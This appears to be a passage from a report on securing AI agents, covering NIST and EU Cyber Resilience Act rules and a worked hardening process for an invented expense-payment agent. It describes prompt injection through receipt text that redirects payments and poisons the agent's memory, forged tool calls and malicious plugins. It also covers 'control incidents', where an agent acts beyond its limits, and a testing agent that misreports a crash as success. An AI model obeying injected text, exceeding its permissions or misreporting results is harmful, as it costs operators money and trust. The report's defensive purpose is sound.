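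In the US, most standards work is still at an early stage. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes work on industry standards, open-source protocols and agent security research, but sets no requirements. NIST is also planning overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed subjects. The only draft so far, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), covers predictive models. It assumes that an organisation already has NIST's controls for systems of moderate impact, so an overlay would add to ordinary security.

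The project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS in October because a presidential order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Anyone looking for the latest US guidance should search for both terms.

NIST has made more progress on identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises a NIST post of 27 October. NIST recommends that each agent have a separate identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and that the agent's access be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle.

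*AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle*, part of AWS's guidance on agents, recommends using AI to scan design documents, code changes and running applications, and giving each finding a severity rating and a confidence score. AWS sells the scanner it recommends and gives no figures for how well it works. OWASP's top ten for agentic applications, which the six agencies include in their reading list, is most useful as a set of risks to consider in a threat model.

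| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty | Applies since 11 September 2026 | Binding on manufacturers |
| European Commission guidance on the Act | 27 July 2026 | Final, not binding |
| Joint guidance from six agencies | 1 May 2026 | Final, advice |
| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | 16 October 2026 | Final, voluntary |
| NIST identity principles | 27 October 2026 | Blog post, practice guide to follow |
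| NIST overlays for agents | None | Planned, no draft, use will be optional |
| OWASP top ten for agents | 2026 edition | Advice |
| OWASP severity scoring for agents | None | Draft |
| AWS guidance on agents | Undated | Vendor advice |

### The EU duty to report exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 2027, but NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026.

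Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), manufacturers have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which are those with reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them. They also have to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, for example by introducing malicious code into it. According to *CRA reporting obligations*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, even a very serious flaw doesn't have to be reported until somebody exploits it. AIR's demonstration of Plugin4Shell would therefore not have counted. The LiteLLM attack, in which an intruder distributed a version that stole credentials, looks like a severe incident if the Act covers that product.

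The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a page on the reporting duty.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

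A maker counts as aware once a first assessment gives it reasonable certainty. If that happens at 9 am on a Monday, the early warning is due at 9 am on Tuesday and the full notification at 9 am on Thursday. The two final deadlines start differently, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide. For an exploited flaw, the final report has no due date until a fix or mitigation exists, so the reporting duty doesn't force a maker to fix the flaw quickly.

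The Act covers "products with digital elements". CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that this means any software or hardware product together with its remote data processing. Software that users only access remotely is outside the Act unless it supports such a product. The Act therefore probably covers a coding agent that developers install, such as Claude Code, and a phone app whose agent runs in the maker's cloud. It probably doesn't cover a support agent on a shop's website or a system like Lilli that a company runs for its own staff.

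A company that sells software under its own name counts as the manufacturer even if others wrote the code. Companies that sell products built on OpenClaw would therefore themselves have to report attacks on those products. *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, indicates that this duty does not yet apply to open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects.

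The maker must also report an exploited flaw in a component of its product, such as a library, unless the flaw can't be exploited in that product or hasn't been. Tracing a library flaw through an agent, as Ji and colleagues did, could help the maker determine whether this exception applies, but a maker that starts tracing after hearing of an attack has little time for it.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty covers products already on the market and continues after support ends. If Gemini CLI falls under the Act and Google learns of a real attack through Plugin4Shell, Google would have to report it even though it won't fix the flaw. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11 2026* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance isn't binding but that authorities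 will probably follow it.

A proposed amendment, the Digital Omnibus, would create one entry point for reports under several EU laws without changing their thresholds or deadlines. It was still in the legislative process shortly before the reporting duty began. Companies that only run agents can have other duties, such as the GDPR's requirement to report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours.

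### Inventory and threat model

None of these texts gives an operator a complete process, but together with the cases they suggest one. Suppose a company uses an agent to handle expense claims. An employee uploads a receipt, and the agent reads it, checks the claim against company policy and pays claims of up to 500 euros. A manager decides on larger ones. The agent also keeps notes on suppliers and past decisions.

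The company first needs an **inventory**, because it can't test a component or revoke a key that it has forgotten. Saul (2026), the head of Amazon's incident response team, recommends in the slides *Incident response preparation AI systems* listing every key, service account and chain of trust between services, and following the data from end to end. At minimum, the inventory should have one line for each component, including test copies, with its version, its owner, the data it can read and the actions its credentials allow.

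The last of these entries often reveals a problem before any testing. The expense agent's runtime refuses payments above 500 euros, but the agent's key to the payments system may allow payments of any size to any account. The six agencies describe a similar case, in which a company gave a procurement agent broad access to contracts and finance. An attacker who compromised a minor tool gained that access, and the logs looked normal because the actions came from a trusted agent.

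The **threat model** then describes who might attack, how they could reach the agent and what they could gain. Without one, testers tend to try the attacks they already know. For each threat, it should record at least the attacker, the entry point, the worst result and the protection meant to prevent it. The expense agent's list should include a supplier who writes hostile text on a receipt, a dishonest employee, a malicious plugin, and the agent exceeding its task without an attacker.

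Czarniak argues that people should lead this work. Code rarely shows what a business intended, and an AI agent that consults the company's documents may rely on an outdated diagram. A person is more likely to ask why a service can read the whole database in the first place.

### Tests for each layer

Testing each layer separately shows which protections still work when another fails. If the company only tests the finished agent with hostile receipts, a cautious model may reject them all, and the company won't discover that the payment tool would accept anything.

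| Layer | Test on a copy of the expense agent | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Receipts with hidden instructions, rewritten after each failure | A success rate below a limit set in advance |
| Runtime | A forged tool call for another employee's claim | Refusal |
| Tools and credentials | A request for 5,000 euros made directly with the agent's key | Refusal by the payments system |
| Plugins | A pinned plugin whose repository supplies different code | Installation stops |
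| Memory | A false note about a supplier, followed by a restart | No effect on the next payment |
| Host | A program in the sandbox that tries to read the key file | Refusal |
| Network | A connection to an outside address | Refusal and an alert |

Each test record should include at least the version tested, the number of attempts, the required result and the actual result. Testers should write down the required result before running the test, especially if an AI agent runs it. Czarniak notes that agents do well when success is obvious, as when a program crashes, but struggle with flaws such as faulty authorisation. An agent's malformed attack might crash an unrelated program, and the agent might then report that crash as a success.

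### Findings, severity and deadlines

Every confirmed problem goes into a **findings register**, and someone is responsible for it until it is closed. Czarniak recommends merging duplicate reports before ranking them. Each entry contains at least the finder, the date, the affected version, the evidence, the cause, what an attacker needs and what the attacker gains. The last two help the team find flaws that can be combined, as some of OpenClaw's could.

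A written **severity rule** keeps two analysts from giving the same flaw different deadlines. CVSS is a reasonable start, but it doesn't capture everything that makes a flaw in an agent urgent. The four additions below are a proposal, and no final standard contains them as a set. The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but for choosing safeguards rather than scoring flaws. CVSS 4.0 has an optional field for recovery after an attack, but that field doesn't affect the score.

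| Proposed addition | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Authority held | Do the agent's permissions allow more harm than the test showed? | Raise the priority one band |
| Reversibility | Could the attack do something the company can't undo within a day? | Raise the priority one band |
| Persistence in memory | Would the effect survive a restart or an update? | Raise the priority one band and add a memory review to the repair |
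| Chaining | Does this flaw supply what another open flaw requires? | Score the two as one attack and give both the result |

The first three questions together should raise the priority by one band at most, because CVSS already counts part of the damage they describe. The CVSS score should stay unchanged so that others can compare it with published advisories. Nobody has the data to choose weights for each answer, so adding points would only look more exact. If almost every finding moves up a band, the questions are too broad and the ranking no longer helps.

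The **repair deadline** should have two parts, one for containment, such as switching off a tool or blocking outside access, and one for the full repair. Containment needs its own deadline because of cases like Langflow, where attacks began within 20 hours. Reasonable starting values for the two deadlines are one and seven days for critical findings, three and 30 days for high ones, and 14 and 90 days for medium ones. These values are proposals too, and Czarniak notes that outside rules, such as CISA directives, override a company's own deadlines. The record should include both dates and the person responsible for each.

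### Verification and accepted risk

**Verification** is necessary because a fix can stop the reported attack but leave its cause in place, as many fixes in PatchBench did. Someone other than the author of the fix should repeat the original attack, try variants, and confirm that normal work still succeeds. The record should include at least the tester's name, the version and the results. A finding should stay open until the clean-up, such as replacing exposed keys, is also done.

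Some risk usually remains after a fix, and someone with authority over the business, not the developer who wrote the fix, has to decide whether to accept it. The **risk acceptance** should describe the harm in terms the decision-maker understands, such as "a false claim of up to 500 euros could be paid". It should also include the decision-maker's name, the reason and an end date, because an acceptance without an end date tends to outlast the conditions that justified it.

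### Disclosure and the incident plan

A **disclosure policy** gives outsiders a contact, lists the systems they may test (which was unclear with Lilli) and sets a deadline for the first reply. For agents, the policy should accept reports of prompt injection that leads to a harmful action, even if no single line of code is at fault. The maker can then decide whether to fix the model, the runtime or the permissions.

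If outside users run the software, the maker should publish an advisory and request a CVE once a fix is available, even if most copies update automatically. When other products share the flaw, as with Plugin4Shell, the makers can agree to publish their advisories on the same date. The maker should record at least who reported the flaw, whom it told and when, and where the advisory is.

The **incident plan** covers attacks on the agent and harm that the agent causes by itself. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the term "control incident" from the October practices by NIST, the NSA and CISA, which means that an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. OpenAI's agent on the Medicare portal appears to fit this definition. Prompt injection, such as a hostile receipt that the agent obeys, doesn't count because an attacker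 gave the instruction. A control incident may require notifying an outside party whose system the agent entered, so the plan needs separate procedures for control incidents and attacks.

Saul suggests deciding beforehand what the company can isolate without stopping its business, and what harm doing nothing would cause. The company could switch off the expense agent with little disruption, because staff could pay claims by hand for a week. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports warnings from a NIST workshop that agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. This is a reason to automate some containment, which Czarniak wants carried out by fixed, tested procedures, with AI limited to sorting alerts and making recommendations.

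At minimum, the record lists who may stop the agent, which keys to revoke, which logs to save and whom to notify, followed by the recovery steps described for Ruflo. Before restarting agents, operators should check that monitors, logging, egress lists and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST plans to update its general incident response guide to cover AI.

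### A complete findings record

The record below is for the invented expense agent. All names, dates and results are made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | EXP-014: text on a receipt can change the account that receives a payment |
| Discovery | 2 November 2026, by R. Osei in a planned penetration test of agent version 3.2 |
| Evidence | 6 of 40 hostile receipts redirected a payment in the test copy. One also left a note in memory that redirected two later claims. |
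| Cause | The payment tool took the account number from the model's tool call. The runtime saved account numbers in the agent's notes. |
| Attacker needs | An employee who uploads the attacker's receipt |
| Attacker gains | Up to 500 euros per claim, including later claims by other employees |
| CVSS 3.1 | 6.5, medium. Network access, low complexity, no privileges, user interaction required, high loss of integrity only. Complexity is low because a supplier can send many receipts. |
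| Proposed additions | Authority: yes, the key allows larger payments. Not reversible within a day: yes. Persistence: yes. Chaining: no. Priority rises to high. |
| Deadlines | Containment by 5 November, repair by 2 December. Owner: L. Brandt |
| Containment | On 2 November, L. Brandt switched off the payment tool. Staff paid claims by hand. |
| Fix | Version 3.3, 16 November. The tool reads the account from payroll records. The runtime no longer saves account numbers. The payments system refuses the agent's key for other accounts or more than 500 euros. |
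| Search for the same mistake | The team found it in the tool for travel advances and opened EXP-015. |
| Clean-up | The team compared all 2,310 payments since launch with payroll records and found no mismatch. It emptied the agent's notes. It kept the key, because the test gave no access to it. |
| Retest | 18 November, by M. Ferrer, who did not work on the fix. 0 of 40 original receipts and 0 of 60 new ones redirected a payment. The tool ignored the account number in 12 of 12 forged calls. The payments system refused the key for an outside account and for 501 euros. 200 of 200 ordinary claims went through correctly. |
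| Remaining risk | A hostile receipt may still get a false claim of up to 500 euros paid to the employee who uploaded it. |
| Acceptance | Finance director H. Lindqvist, until 31 May 2027, because a clerk checks 50 paid claims each month |
| Disclosure | No outside users and no sign of an attack, so no advisory. The team informed the auditors. |
| Closed | 20 November 2026 |

The CVSS score would also be 6.5 if the attacker were an employee, because needing an account lowers it by the same amount as needing someone else to upload the receipt. If the company had used CVSS alone, it would have had 90 days to fix a flaw that sends money to strangers.

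The retest with receipts is the weaker evidence. Even if the 100 receipts were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. The forged calls and the direct requests to the payments system are more convincing because they test the case where the attacker already controls what the model writes.

### Events that reopen testing

A closed record describes one version of the agent. The six agencies recommend re-evaluating agents with different models, tools and levels of access. Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive for most companies, so the process should specify which tests to repeat after each type of change.

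| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or system prompt | Injection tests and ordinary tasks |
| New tool, plugin or plugin version | Forged calls, limits on its credential, and injections that try to misuse it |
| New permission or higher limit | The threat model, tests of the new authority, and every risk acceptance that relied on the old one |
| New source of text or new group of users | Injection tests and access between users |
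| New machine image, sandbox version or network rule | Host and network tests |
| New advisory for a component | Tests of that component and others like it |
| Incident, near miss or expired risk acceptance | The original finding and the assumptions behind it |

A change in permissions is easy to miss because the code and the model stay the same. If the expense agent's limit rises from 500 to 5,000 euros, the finance director's acceptance of EXP-014 no longer matches the risk.

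### Whether the documents become paperwork

A documented hardening process may produce paperwork rather than security. At OpenClaw and in Maiti's fleet, the documents did not fully match the running systems, which gives this concern some support. A team that has to respond to more than 100 recommended practices may also spend its time on the easy ones.

The risk is lower if the company can compare each document with the running system. The agencies advise checking the registry of agents against the agents that are live. A script can do this every night, and any live agent missing from the registry becomes a finding. Every few months, someone outside the team can pick a few closed findings and repeat the attacks. If several succeed, the register has been listing intended fixes as completed, and the company should reopen the other closed findings. It can also drop any field that nobody has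 used to make a decision. A small company with one harmless agent could document the whole process in a short spreadsheet.

The best evidence that a control works is a test in which an attack succeeds with the control off and fails with it on, while ordinary tasks still work. If the attack fails in both cases, the test shows nothing about the control. The result should come from the protected system, such as a bank's refusal of a payment, because the agent's own report can be wrong. A signed policy or a vendor's certificate doesn't provide this evidence.

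Monitoring is harder to test, and official methods are scarce. NIST (2026) found repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment. The six agencies warn that existing security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. An operator can still test its own alarms by having the agent attempt a forbidden but harmless action without warning the staff on duty. The useful measurements are whether the alert arrived and how long a person took to stop the agent.

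The October practices also suggest using canaries, which are decoys that alert the operator when an agent reaches something outside its limits. An alert shows that the isolation has failed, but the absence of alerts is weak evidence that it is working unless somebody has recently triggered the canary on purpose and confirmed that the alert came through.
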